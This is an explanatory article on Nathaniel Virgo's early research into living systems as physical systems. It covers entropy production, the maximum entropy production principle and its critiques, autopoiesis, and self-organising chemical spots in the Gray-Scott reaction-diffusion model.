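# Nathaniel Virgo's early research on living systems: entropy production, self-organising chemistry and the boundaries of organisms

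## Living things as physical systems: the background

Nathaniel Virgo is a researcher in artificial life, the field that studies living processes by building models of them. He is now best known for mathematical work on what it takes for a physical system to count as an agent with beliefs and goals. Before that, he studied organisms and ecosystems as physical systems, alongside storms and chemical patterns that also last only as long as energy flows through them. This earlier work drew on thermodynamics, chemistry and autopoiesis, a theory of life from the 1970s.

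Virgo's research on living systems began with a doctorate at the University of Sussex, where Inman Harvey supervised his thesis, *Thermodynamics and the Structure of Living Systems* (2011). He went on to the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena and to Takashi Ikegami's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. He gave both addresses in *Motility at the Origin of Life* (2013), which he wrote with Ikegami and Tom Froese. He then moved to the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), also in Tokyo. He was a Specially Appointed Associate Professor there when he and Martin Biehl led a project on agency, *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, from 2021 to 2024. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, published with Biehl and colleagues in August 2025, he listed the University of Hertfordshire as his first affiliation and ELSI as his second.

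### Entropy and free energy

A gas spreads through a box because its molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways throughout the box than in one corner. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a given large-scale description, such as the amount of gas, its temperature and its volume. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. This explains the everyday observation, repeated in a University of Waikato blog post, that hot and cold mix to make warm, but warm never separates into hot and cold without outside help.

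A body at absolute temperature T₁ that gives up heat Q loses entropy Q/T₁, and a cooler body at T₂ that takes in the same heat gains Q/T₂, so total entropy rises by Q(1/T₂ − 1/T₁). If 1,000 joules pass every second from a body at 400 kelvin to one at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy each second and the cold body gains about 3.33. The difference, about 0.83 joules per kelvin per second, is the entropy production, the rate at which the process increases total entropy.

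Energy is conserved in this example, but less of it can now do work. An ideal engine placed between the two bodies could have turned a quarter of the heat, 250 joules a second, into work. Heat that leaks across directly does no work, and once it is at 300 kelvin in surroundings at the same temperature, it can no longer do any. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. For a system at constant temperature T and volume, it is F = U − TS, where U is the energy and S the entropy, so a rise in entropy at fixed energy lowers the free energy.

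An adult animal gives off about as much energy as it takes in, so it does not use energy up. It uses up free energy. One line of bookkeeping makes the point:

dS/dt = σ − J

Here S is the entropy of the body, σ is the rate at which chemical reactions, friction and heat flow inside the body produce entropy, and J is the net rate at which entropy leaves in heat and waste. By the second law, σ cannot be negative. To stay roughly as it is, with dS/dt near zero, the animal must export entropy as fast as it produces it, which is possible only while food rich in free energy keeps arriving. When the supply stops, the reactions run down and the body drifts towards equilibrium, a state with no further net change.

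Erwin Schrödinger made this argument famous in his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, where he asked how an organism avoids decaying rapidly into equilibrium. Scientific American illustrates his answer with a plant, which absorbs concentrated energy as sunlight, uses it to build sugars, and gives off energy in a much more dilute form as infrared light. The plant keeps its internal order while the entropy of the universe increases, so it doesn't violate the second law. Schrödinger also wondered whether living matter might obey undiscovered physical laws, and *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) credits that speculation with leading generations of researchers to study the physics of self-organisation. Virgo placed his thesis in the same tradition.

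### Dissipative structures

The physical chemist Ilya Prigogine coined the term "dissipative structure" for structures maintained by a continuous flow of energy or matter. A whirlpool, for example, keeps its shape because water keeps running through it, unlike a stone, whose bonds resist change. Virgo has compared dissipative structures to the ship of Theseus, since they can persist while every atom in them is replaced.

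Virgo's standard example is the hurricane, which runs on the temperature difference between the warm sea surface and the cold upper atmosphere. Water evaporates from the sea, and the moist air rises, cools and releases heat as the vapour condenses. This heat strengthens the updraught and lowers the pressure at the surface, which draws in more air that picks up vapour as it crosses the water. The wind thus helps to maintain the conditions that produce it. Over land, the hurricane loses its supply of warm water and dissipates. He calls a hurricane "precarious" because enough disruption ends it for good, and "individuated" because its own processes keep it localised as a distinct thing.

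Nobody in this literature thinks that a hurricane is alive, and *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* argues that being a dissipative structure cannot define life, because candle flames and vortices are dissipative structures too. It also objects that such structures appear by sudden transitions, whereas the passage from inert to living matter ought to be continuous. This second objection works only if life had to arise in one sudden transition, since a long series of small ones could look gradual enough. A storm and a cell arguably also differ in how they receive their energy. According to Soft Machines' *Life, death and active matter*, the free energy that drives a stirred tank or a heated pan enters from outside, while in a swimming bacterium the input is in some sense internal.

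Virgo treated living things as one subclass of dissipative structures, distinguished from most of the others by features such as membranes and genetic material. He did not offer this as a definition of life. On this view, biologists can use a typhoon or a chemical pattern somewhat as they use a fruit fly, because it is simple enough to study closely and some of what they learn may apply to living things more generally.

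### A gradient that depends on the system

In a textbook problem, an experimenter typically fixes the conditions at a system's edges. For example, one end of a metal bar sits in boiling water and the other in ice, and the two temperatures stay the same however much heat the bar conducts. Virgo wanted to know how a system behaves when the gradient that drives it depends on the system's own activity.

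Virgo concentrated on what he named negative feedback boundary conditions, under which the gradient driving a flow shrinks as the flow grows. The atmosphere is an example, because carrying heat from the tropics to the poles reduces the temperature difference that drives the flow. Evidence from climate science suggests that some such systems settle into the state in which they produce entropy fastest. This conjecture is known as the maximum entropy production principle, and in much of his thesis Virgo tries to justify it using statistical mechanics.

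The thesis introduces the biological case with a flow reactor. This is a container that receives a food chemical at a constant rate and overflows, so that its volume stays the same and some of the mixture is always leaving. Call the supply rate f, and let the overflow remove food at a rate wc, where c is the concentration of food and w a constant. If N organisms each eat at rate m, the concentration stops changing when supply equals losses:

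f = wc + Nm, so c = (f − Nm)/w

With f at 10 units an hour and w at 0.1, an empty reactor fills to a food concentration of 100. A population that eats 8 units an hour brings it down to 20. The food is the organisms' source of free energy, so the population lowers the quality of its own environment by living there.

Virgo then let the population evolve, modelling organisms as chemical engines that use their output to maintain themselves and to produce new engines. Lineages with faster and more efficient metabolisms take over, total consumption rises, and the free energy available in each unit of the surrounding mixture falls until slower types can no longer survive. Run backwards, the model suggests a hypothesis about the origin of life. Before there were organisms to consume them, energy-rich molecules from geothermal sources or from sunlight acting on the atmosphere could have built up to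 much higher concentrations than in any environment today. An early organism would then have had to process less material to maintain itself, so a crude metabolism might have been enough. This would help explain how life could have started without machinery as intricate as a modern cell's. The hypothesis assumes that some of these molecules were stable enough to accumulate, which Virgo thought reasonable but did not test.

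The rest of the thesis extends the idea of feedback in two ways. In one chapter, Virgo uses simulated chemistry to argue that negative feedback may have helped to split living matter into separate organisms. In another, he reverses the feedback, so that the driving force increases whenever the system behaves in a chosen way. This was inspired by Pask's ear, a device in which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a chemical solution and rewarded them with current for responding to sound. In Virgo's model, droplets leave trails of moisture that influence the paths of later droplets. Over thousands of droplets, the trails grew into a structure that steered later droplets more and more accurately towards the rewarded behaviour. Virgo thought this might help explain how bodies develop.

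### Autopoiesis and autocatalysis

Thermodynamics explains what an organism needs in order to persist, but not what makes it one organism. For that Virgo turned to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who proposed the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, in 1972 as a tentative definition of life. An autopoietic system, on their definition, is a network of processes that produces components, and it satisfies two conditions:

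- Through their interactions, the components continually regenerate the network that produced them.
- The components make the system a concrete unity in space, by marking out the region in which the network exists.

A living cell fits this description well. Its enzymes build proteins, including more enzymes, and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on working.

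Maturana and Varela used "processes" to mean the production, transformation and destruction of components, but they gave no examples. Virgo gave his own in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, a 2015 talk at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute. He interpreted the term broadly, including single steps of metabolism, the transport of ions across a membrane, reacting to a stimulus, learning to walk and growing a liver. If all of these belong to one network, and the organism is that network, then behaviour is as much a part of the organism as its chemistry.

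The definition does not mention evolution, and Virgo described it as a reaction against evolutionary accounts of life. Many philosophers would consider this omission a fatal flaw, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls any attempt to define life without its evolutionary history futile. The mule supports Maturana and Varela's position, because it is plainly alive although it will probably leave no descendants, and a biologist can establish that it is alive without knowing its ancestry. But the mule's organisation is a product of evolution, and autopoiesis does not explain how that organisation arose. The two approaches may address different questions, namely what keeps an organism going and how organisms of its kind came to exist.

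The simplest chemical relative of self-production is autocatalysis, in which the product of a reaction speeds up its own production. Froese and colleagues used this example:

A + 2B → 3B

Two molecules of B react with one of A to produce three of B, so the net effect is to turn one A, the "food", into one more B. With concentrations a and b, the reaction runs at a rate proportional to ab², so doubling the amount of B makes it four times as fast, and without any B it does not start. B forms faster as it accumulates, until A runs short, so the system is again depleting its own gradient. A cycle of several reactions can have the same effect even if none of them is autocatalytic alone, provided that one turn of the cycle yields more of some ingredient than went in.

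In a well-stirred flask, B regenerates itself but spreads throughout the flask, so it does not form a unity in space and is not autopoietic. Varela, writing with the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, held that an autopoietic system must have a membrane, but Virgo came to think this was a mistake.

### Life, mind and the first organisms

The RIKEN talk started from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that Varela helped to found. Enactivists hold that life and mind are continuous, each resembling the other. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, the sugar is only a molecule, and it counts as good only because the bacterium depends on it to stay alive. Enactivists see this as the beginning of meaning and purpose, and human thought as a much more elaborate version of the same activity.

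Enactivists had argued that nobody can understand a mind apart from its body and surroundings. Virgo reasoned that if life and mind are continuous, the same should be true of life, and therefore of the origin of life.

The strength of the continuity claim depends on how broadly "cognition" is defined. If it covers any response that helps a system stay in existence, then bacteria have it and the claim is nearly true by definition, but if it requires beliefs or experience, self-maintenance alone does not establish it. Virgo flagged this ambiguity in his slides with a "terminology clash alert" beside "cognition", and he put similar alerts beside "metabolism", "representation" and "information". He ended by asking his audience, as an open question, how life and mind are related and whether life came before mind.

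Researchers on the origin of life have long been divided between replicator-first and metabolism-first accounts. Replicator-first accounts begin with a molecule, most often RNA, that carries information and copies itself, while metabolism-first accounts begin with chemistry that sustains itself and have genes appear later. A weakness of the replicator-first view is that replication by itself did not lead to complexity in laboratory experiments. When Sol Spiegelman and Leslie Orgel let RNA replicate with no other function to perform, the strands became shorter and shorter because short ones copy faster. The metabolism-first view has a different weakness, which is that a self-sustaining mixture can pass on its chemical composition when it divides, but this provides far fewer variants for selection to act on than a genetic code does.

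By 2013, Froese and colleagues thought the two camps were converging on a first organism that combined information, metabolism and an enclosing compartment. They found this compromise unsatisfactory because hurricanes maintain themselves and computer viruses replicate, yet few people call either alive. The researchers therefore saw little reason to expect that simply combining self-maintenance with replication would produce life. They argued that the compromise left out how an organism moves, responds to its surroundings and develops during its own lifetime. They proposed that simple forms of such behaviour could have existed from the beginning, perhaps before membranes.

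## Heat flow in planetary atmospheres and maximum entropy production

The maximum entropy production principle began as an empirical finding about the Earth's climate. In the 1970s the atmospheric scientist Garth Paltridge wanted to estimate how much heat flows from the tropics to the poles without modelling every wind and current. He divided the Earth into ten boxes and wrote an energy balance for each, but many sets of flows satisfied the balances. To choose among them, he tried several quantities that the real climate might maximise or minimise. He found that the flows that produce entropy fastest within the atmosphere closely matched the observed ones, though he had no theory to explain why.

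In *The Lucky Engine* (2025), the planetary scientist Ralph Lorenz recalls that in 2001 he and his colleagues Lunine, Withers and McKay found that Mars and Saturn's moon Titan, like Earth, have temperature differences between equator and poles consistent with maximum entropy production. This made it less likely that the result for Earth was a coincidence, because the three climates differ in sunlight, air density and rotation, and their heat flows differ by a factor of about a hundred. Critics objected that the calculation left out density and rotation, which plainly affect how air carries heat.

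### The two-box model

Lorenz and his colleagues used only two boxes of equal area, one for the tropics and one for the higher latitudes. In Virgo's version of the model, sunlight heats the tropical box at rate I_E and the polar box at a lower rate I_P. Each box radiates heat to space in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and the air carries heat from the tropics to the poles at an unknown rate Q. In a steady state, each box loses as much heat as it gains:

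Q = I_E − kT_E⁴

−Q = I_P − kT_P⁴

If all the flows are per square metre, k is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²/K⁴. The two equations contain three unknowns, so the conservation of energy cannot settle Q. For any chosen Q they give the two temperatures, and the transported heat then produces entropy at the rate

σ = Q(1/T_P − 1/T_E)

Lorenz uses inputs of 300 and 170 W/m² for the Earth. With these, the model gives:

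| Heat flow Q (W/m²) | Tropics (K) | Poles (K) | Entropy production (mW/m²/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269.7 | 234.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 267.4 | 237.4 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 262.2 | 244.3 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 257.7 | 249.6 | 6.3 |
| 65 | 253.7 | 253.7 | 0 |

The model's temperatures are lower than the real Earth's because it leaves out the greenhouse effect. Entropy production is zero when no heat flows and again at Q = 65, where the tropics and the poles are equally warm. Any larger flow would have to run from cold to hot. Entropy production peaks at a flow of about 32, which is the value the principle predicts.

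In the two-box model, a larger heat flow Q cools the tropics and warms the poles, which shrinks the gradient, 1/T_P − 1/T_E. Virgo called this arrangement negative feedback boundary conditions. Entropy production is the flow multiplied by the gradient, so it peaks between no flow and the largest possible flow.

Virgo also applies the term to flows other than heat. For an electric current, the gradient is the voltage divided by the temperature. For a chemical reaction, it is the drop in chemical potential (free energy per mole) from reactants to products, divided by the temperature.

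Virgo used an ordinary resistor to show that the principle cannot hold for everything under these conditions. In his example, a power supply provides 10 volts at zero current and loses one volt for every ampere drawn from it. A device connected to this supply can give off at most 25 watts of heat, at 5 amperes and 5 volts. A 4-ohm resistor, however, draws 2 amperes at 8 volts and gives off 16 watts. Ohm's law and the behaviour of the supply determine the current, leaving nothing for the principle to determine. Its supporters therefore restrict it to systems with enough internal freedom to settle at many different flows. A useful theory would have to identify those systems in advance.

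### The system boundary problem

Christopher Essex raised a different objection, which is that these models leave out the entropy produced when the Earth absorbs sunlight. Solar radiation has an effective temperature of about 5,700 K, and its energy drops to a few hundred kelvin when the planet absorbs it. Adding this contribution to the two-box model gives

σ_total = (I_E − Q)/T_E + (I_P + Q)/T_P − (I_E + I_P)/5700

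With the same inputs, the total is about 1,756 mW/m²/K at Q = 0, 1,766 at Q = 32 and 1,770 at Q = 65. The maximum is now at the largest possible flow, where the poles are as warm as the tropics, which is plainly wrong for the Earth.

The principle works well if the system consists only of the moving air, but badly if it also includes the sunlight. Virgo called this the system boundary problem. He regarded the principle as incomplete until somebody could say where to draw the boundary and why.

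### Probability as knowledge

Virgo looked for the answer in the work of the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Statistical mechanics assigns probabilities to the microscopic states of a system, such as the possible arrangements of the molecules in a gas. One can interpret these probabilities as the fraction of time the gas spends in each state, but Jaynes interpreted them as a description of what an observer knows.

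His rule, maximum entropy inference, is to choose the probabilities p_i that maximise the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, while remaining consistent with what the observer knows. If a ball is in one of four boxes and nothing else is known, the rule gives each box a probability of one quarter, for an entropy of two bits. Dividing the probability equally between only two of the boxes would reduce the entropy to one bit, because it assumes one bit of information that the observer doesn't have. For a gas with a known average energy, the rule gives the standard formula of equilibrium physics, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. If a prediction fails, the observer has overlooked some constraint on the system.

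The maximum entropy production principle is a conjecture about what physical systems do, and is easily confused with maximum entropy inference, a rule for reasoning developed by Jaynes. Roderick Dewar tried to derive the conjecture from the rule. In *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem* (2003), he applied Jaynes's method to whole microscopic histories of a system instead of its states at one moment. He offered a second derivation in 2005.

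In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, Bruers (2007) checked both derivations against a simple network of sites with random flows between them and found both flawed. The 2003 derivation assumes that more histories are available at higher rates of entropy production, but in the network fewer were available, so near equilibrium the same reasoning led to minimum entropy production. The 2005 derivation relies on an approximation that works only for small flows close to equilibrium, whereas supporters of the principle want to apply it far from equilibrium. Bruers also pointed out that Paltridge had maximised the entropy production of one unknown flow, which is a different principle from the ones Dewar had tried to derive.

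The physicists Grinstein and Linsker criticised the derivations too. Virgo admitted that he had never been able to follow a crucial step in the 2003 version, and he found nothing in the mathematics that would exclude the absorption of sunlight. In *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem*, Dewar and Maritan (2011) conceded that such criticisms were right on technical grounds.

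### Virgo's argument

Virgo published his own argument in 2010 and developed it in a chapter of his thesis. It starts with an observer who measures a system and wants to predict its later state. Under Jaynes's rule, the observer maximises the entropy of that later state, subject to the measurements and to what is known about how fast the system can change. An isolated system cannot export entropy and its present entropy is fixed, so maximising its later entropy is the same as maximising the entropy it produces in between. The argument does not require a steady state.

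Virgo described this as a sketch of what a proof might look like, because it treats two kinds of entropy as the same. The entropy that the observer maximises depends on measurements made now and on knowledge of the dynamics, whereas thermodynamic entropy depends only on measurements made at the later time and can be larger. If the observer knows the microscopic dynamics completely, the entropy being maximised does not grow at all, although the thermodynamic entropy may. Virgo assumed that the two are nearly equal for large systems, but wrote that the validity of this step "remains to be shown".

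The argument also applies only to isolated systems, and an atmosphere is not isolated. The Solar System is nearly isolated, but applying the argument to all of it means counting the absorption of sunlight, which gives the wrong heat flow for the Earth.

Virgo imagined two ways of heating and cooling the same atmosphere. The first resembles the real situation: heat flows in from a very hot source and out to cold space, producing a great deal of entropy. In the second, an engine drives ideal heat pumps, which add and remove heat without producing any entropy. An operator adjusts the pumps so that, at every temperature, each part of the atmosphere gains and loses heat at the same rates as in the first arrangement. The atmosphere must therefore respond in the same way to both. Yet total entropy production is greatest at the largest possible Q with the hot source, and at an intermediate Q with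 the pumps. One could even put the maximum at any chosen Q by adding a device that measures the temperatures and, when they match that Q, starts an unrelated process that produces a lot of entropy.

Virgo concluded that Q must not depend on anything that cannot affect it. The observer should therefore use only the relation between temperature and heating at the edge of the atmosphere, and treat the rest of the environment as unknown. Jaynes's rule then applies to the environment as well. If the environment can hold at most S units of entropy, and the atmosphere will export s units into it over the period in question, the environment must start with at most S − s units. Maximising its starting entropy gives exactly S − s, which leaves no room for entropy that the environment produces itself. The observer should therefore assume that the environment supplies heat as the ideal pumps do, so only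 the atmosphere's entropy production is left to maximise.

This suggests a general rule that the boundary should include as much as possible but leave out any process that cannot affect the unknown flow. Virgo called this part of the argument "very tentative". Its weak point is that it treats the environment as unknown, even though we know that sunlight heats the Earth irreversibly and Jaynes's rule normally uses all available knowledge. Virgo answered that this knowledge has no bearing on Q. That is a good reason not to count the entropy produced by absorbing sunlight, but it does not show that the air maximises the entropy it produces itself. That claim still depends on the step that equates the two kinds of entropy.

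A year later, Dewar and Maritan offered another argument that also assumed ignorance of the environment. By their count, a steady state that produces entropy at rate σ for a time τ is compatible with exp(τσ/k_B) different histories of its surroundings, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If all these histories are equally likely, the state with the highest entropy production becomes overwhelmingly the most probable over a long period. They described their proof as largely heuristic and said that where to place the boundary was still unresolved.

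### Tests with convecting fluids

A layer of fluid heated from below is a simpler system than an atmosphere, and some physicists regarded it as a prime example of maximum entropy production. But in nearly all their studies, they had held the top and bottom at constant temperatures. This fixes the temperature gradient, so maximum entropy production only means maximum heat flow.

In *Natural Convection of a 2D Boussinesq Fluid does NOT Maximise Entropy Production*, Bartlett and Bullock (2014) simulated a two-dimensional fluid under Virgo's negative feedback boundary conditions. Each boundary took in heat at a constant rate and gave it off in proportion to its own temperature. Under these conditions, the heat flow that maximises entropy production depends only on the boundaries, so the maximum entropy production principle predicts that a viscous fluid will carry exactly as much heat as a thin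 one. The simulated fluids carried far more heat than the predicted amount. In his doctoral thesis, *Why is life?*, Bartlett (2014) concluded that maximum entropy production alone cannot predict how a fluid convects.

The boundaries or the fluids might have prevented the system from reaching the peak in entropy production. *Maximum Entropy Production Is Not a Steady State Attractor* (Bartlett and Virgo, 2016) tested this by changing the boundaries so that the fluids would settle close to the peak anyway, and running 48 combinations of viscosity and thermal diffusivity (how readily heat spreads through the fluid). The heat flow changed smoothly across the peak as the fluid's properties changed, whereas the steady states would have bunched around the peak if it attracted them.

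The principle fits even less well when a fluid is heated at a constant rate. With the heat flow fixed, the principle requires the largest possible temperature difference, but convection reduces the difference because it carries heat more easily than conduction does. Bartlett and Virgo concluded that maximum entropy production is not a general principle of nature. They suggested that convection may instead maximise the ratio of heat flow to temperature difference, which fits all three kinds of boundary.

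The convecting fluid behaves much like Virgo's resistor. Each fluid has its own relation between temperature difference and heat flow, and it settles into a state that satisfies both this relation and the one set by the boundaries. Bartlett and Virgo could not explain why atmospheres would behave differently, though they suggested that a two-dimensional fluid may have too little internal freedom. The 2016 simulations covered only smooth flow, but turbulence had made no difference in the earlier work.

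The results are weaker evidence against a more modest reading of the principle. Dyke and Kleidon (2010), in *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, argue that it succeeds because it is an effective inference procedure, and Virgo treats it the same way. On this view, the fluids show only that the calculation should have included viscosity and thermal diffusivity as constraints. This defence is consistent, but it makes the principle much less useful, since researchers would need to know which constraints matter before they could trust a prediction.

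### Work in 2025 and 2026

The maximum entropy production principle still has no widely accepted derivation, and Lorenz, who helped to make the case for it, writes that it "has yet to find a secure footing". He now proposes a statistical explanation. Heat flow can do work, such as driving winds, and in a steady state friction must use up that work as fast as the heat flow supplies it. If air could circulate in only one way, this balance would fix the heat flow, which would maximise entropy production only if the amount of friction happened to be right. Real atmospheres and oceans combine many kinds of circulation, from planet-wide currents to small eddies. When Lorenz counted the combinations of two kinds of flow that came close to balance, most lay near the maximum.

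This would explain why an atmosphere can reach the maximum when a simple fluid does not, and why density and rotation still matter, because they determine which circulations are possible. If the air is too thin or the planet spins too fast, the atmosphere may be unable to reach the maximum. But the count assumes that the system spends equal time in each allowed combination, which might not be true.

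Other researchers still make much broader claims. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life* (2025) states that the dissipative structure that becomes stable far from equilibrium is the one that produces the most entropy, and extends this to the first organisms. The convection results contradict a claim this general.

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, report laboratory evidence for a related law about the paths systems take as they develop. They applied a voltage to silver particles suspended in alcohol, and the particles assembled into conducting chains. When two samples shared a power supply, usually only one formed a lasting chain, which the researchers interpret as selection of the path that produces entropy fastest. But ordinary circuit theory seems enough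 to explain the competition because, as they point out, the first chain lowers the voltage across both samples and leaves too little for a second to form.

The experiment raises the boundary problem again. The circuit had a resistor in series with the samples, so it worked like the 10-volt supply described above. A device on that supply gives off the most heat at 5 volts, but the total heat, including the supply's, continues to rise as the device's resistance falls further. The silver chains ended up in this lower range of resistance, where most of the heat came from the supply circuit. Virgo's rule excludes heat produced in the supply, so the chains should have stopped at the point where they themselves gave off the most heat. Han and colleagues call the field heavily debated, partly because researchers often do not specify which system's entropy production they mean.

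### Ecosystems and early metabolism

Ecologists had proposed similar principles long before Virgo. Odum and Pinkerton suggested that processes in ecosystems run at the rate that extracts work from the environment fastest. In a steady state, all of this work eventually becomes heat, so their hypothesis is equivalent to maximum entropy production if the temperature of the surroundings does not depend on the rate. In *Entropy Production in Ecosystems*, Virgo and Harvey (2007) built a minimal model of an ecosystem with thermodynamic limits on metabolism to test the principle.

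Entropy production in the flow reactor in Virgo's thesis has the same kind of peak as in the two-box atmosphere. As the organisms eat, waste replaces food, and the difference in chemical potential that drives their metabolism shrinks. Entropy production is zero when nothing eats and would return to zero if the organisms brought food and waste to equilibrium.

Natural selection gives no obvious reason for total consumption to stop rising when entropy production peaks. In Virgo's evolutionary model it keeps rising, because a lineage that eats faster than its neighbours can outcompete them even if the ecosystem as a whole then produces less entropy. Virgo considered several possible limits on consumption, including shortages of other nutrients, predators and parasites, and selection for restraint among relatives or between whole ecosystems.

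Later work on ecosystems has not established the principle. In conventional food-web models, entropy production is higher with life than without it, but once the models include predators as well as their prey, the stable state with the highest entropy production no longer always prevails. In his 2021 thesis, *Towards a non-equilibrium thermodynamic theory of ecosystem assembly and development*, Jacob Cook argued that such principles lack a robust basis in physics and treat ecosystems too coarsely. He derived only a limited principle, that simple systems with two stable states tend to switch between them along paths that generate more entropy. He thought broader principles were unlikely without major advances in theory.

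These objections do not undermine Virgo's hypothesis that the first organisms could have managed with simpler metabolisms, because it needs only negative feedback and natural selection. In the earlier reactor example, food was five times as concentrated before the population began to eat it, so an organism could have collected the same amount from a fifth of the volume. Each mole of food would also have released more free energy, but only by about 4 kilojoules at room temperature for the same concentration of waste, because chemical potential rises with the logarithm of concentration. The richer environment would therefore have helped a slow or wasteful metabolism mainly by making food easier to collect. However, the model assumes that living matter comes in separate organisms.

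## Chemical spots and self-organising autocatalysis

Virgo studied how living matter might first have separated into individuals by simulating a chemical reaction on a surface. He presented the idea in the conference paper *Reaction-diffusion spots as a model for autopoiesis* and developed it in his thesis. With Froese and Ikegami, he then explored how much lifelike behaviour such a system can show without genes or a membrane.

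### The Gray-Scott model

The simulations use the Gray-Scott model, which has two reactions. In A + 2B → 3B, the food A turns into more of the autocatalyst B. In B → P, B decays into an inert product that leaves the surface at once. A and B also diffuse, so their concentrations, a and b, differ from place to place. They change over time according to

∂a/∂t = D_A∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D_B∇²b + ab² − kb

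The terms with ∇² describe diffusion, which carries each chemical from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce. The term ab² is the rate of the autocatalytic reaction, and kb is the rate of decay. The term r(1 − a) is the rate at which food is supplied, as if the surface lay under a solution of A at a concentration of 1, so more food enters where less remains.

In 1993 John Pearson found that the model can produce spirals, labyrinths, travelling waves or spots, depending on the values of r and k. A spot is a small patch rich in B on a surface that otherwise has almost none. In the middle of the patch, the autocatalytic reaction makes B faster than B decays, and the surplus diffuses outwards. Further out, where B is more dilute, it decays faster than it is made, because production falls with the square of its concentration and decay falls only in proportion. The reaction also uses up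 the food, A, in the middle of the patch, and more A diffuses in from the surroundings. The spot keeps its size when all these rates balance. It has no membrane, and its edge is the zone where decay starts to exceed production.

In one experiment, Froese and colleagues set r to 0.032 and k to 0.0942. With food at its full concentration of 1, production then exceeds decay only where b is above 0.0942, so a trace of B dies out. In a well-stirred flask, even a large amount of B would eventually die out. A steady mixture containing B would need ab = k and r(1 − a) = kb, which together give a(1 − a) = k²/r, or about 0.277. This is impossible because a(1 − a) is never more than 0.25. A spot can still survive because it draws in food from the bare surface around it.

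### Precarious and individuated structures

Like a hurricane, a spot is precarious, since enough disruption ends it for good. Virgo later gave a more exact criterion, calling a structure precarious when the conditions for forming it differ from the conditions for maintaining it. A spot needs enough B to form, but it can then persist in conditions where no new spot would arise. Precariousness is a matter of degree. Convection rolls in a heated pan are hardly precarious, since they form again after somebody stirs the liquid. Humans are an extreme case, because the conditions for making one are much more specific than the conditions for keeping one alive.

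A spot is also individuated, because its own processes keep it localised, whereas a puddle stays in place because of the hole it sits in. Individuation normally produces many similar individuals, each with its own history. It does not depend on genetic differences, since clones are separate individuals with the same genes and a chimera is one individual with cells of different genetic origins. Individuation is also a matter of degree. Virgo's examples include sand dunes on Earth and Mars, some of which are clearly separate, some continuous and some ambiguous.

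Froese and colleagues classed both spots and organisms as "precarious, individuated dissipative structures". Their other non-living example, the hurricane, comes from McGregor and Virgo's *Life and Its Close Relatives* (2009).

In the standard model, the food solution stays at a concentration of 1 however much the reaction consumes. In his thesis, Virgo replaced this solution with a reservoir that receives food at a limited rate, so the food concentration falls as consumption rises, which is a form of negative feedback boundary condition. As the concentration fell, the chemical pattern split into separate spots.

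The equations suggest a reason. If the reservoir has concentration c, the supply term becomes r(c − a), and an even layer of B can last only if c is at least 2k/√r. With the values of r and k above, this limit is about 1.05. If the reservoir starts at 1.5, B can cover the whole surface, but it may then consume enough food to bring the reservoir below the limit. Spots can survive at lower concentrations than an even layer because food builds up in the gaps between them.

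Virgo's simulations make it plausible that such feedback also helped divide early living matter into organisms, but they use a reaction already known to form spots. In other chemistries, a dwindling food supply might only thin out the mixture or stop the reaction.

### Movement, division and death

Froese and colleagues describe the spots' movements as approach and avoidance, but do not claim that the mechanism is the same as in organisms. When one side of a spot has more food, B grows faster there and dies away on the other side, so the spot shifts towards the food.

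The researchers tested this with a simulated pipette. When they added chemicals near a spot, it moved towards them, and a large amount of food made it divide in two. When they removed chemicals, the spot moved away, so they could chase it around the surface. If the pipette came too close too quickly, the spot died.

Each spot also uses up the food around it, which makes neighbouring spots move apart. Without this effect they would merge, so their movements help keep them separate individuals. In his 2015 talk, Virgo asked whether such responses count as a form of cognition. A small disturbance can leave a spot intact in a new position, while a large one destroys it.

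On an evenly supplied surface, a spot stays still because it grows equally in all directions. To make spots move by themselves, Froese and colleagues let the waste product P remain on the surface and slow the autocatalytic reaction. They multiplied the reaction rate by e^(−wp), where p is the concentration of waste and w is 0.015. A spot with more waste on one side grows faster on the other, so it moves away from the waste. The trail of waste it leaves behind keeps it moving. One spot followed a spiral path, became trapped in an area full of its own waste and died.

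Laboratory droplets can move in a similar way. In an experiment that Virgo cites, Taro Toyota and colleagues (2009) gave oil droplets a chemical fuel. The droplets swam at 3 to 40 micrometres a second with smaller waste droplets on their rear surfaces, and stopped when waste covered them completely.

### The parasitic tail

One could argue that waste on the surface is an external cause of movement. Froese and colleagues therefore turned to a system from Virgo's thesis with a second autocatalyst, C, which grows by consuming B:

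B + 2C → 3C, and C → P

This subtracts k₂bc² from the equation for b and adds a third equation:

∂c/∂t = D_C∇²c + k₂bc² − k₃c

A small patch of C forms at one side of a spot and consumes the B there. The spot keeps growing on its other side and so moves away, while C follows because it cannot last without B. The result looks like a spot with a tail. It travels at about 4 × 10⁻⁴ distance units per time unit, even on a uniformly supplied surface, and would take about 5,000 time units to cross the 2-by-2 surface in the simulation.

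The tail is a parasite because it consumes B but does not help produce it. Tailed spots usually pass their tails on when they divide, but some offspring are tailless. In calm conditions, tailed spots spread faster into empty areas but cannot invade areas that tailless spots already occupy. The tailless spots eventually crowd them out.

The researchers then disturbed the right-hand half of the surface by removing all the food from a randomly chosen 0.5 by 0.5 square every 1,000 time units. Tailed spots persisted in this half, while tailless spots still outcompeted them in the undisturbed half.

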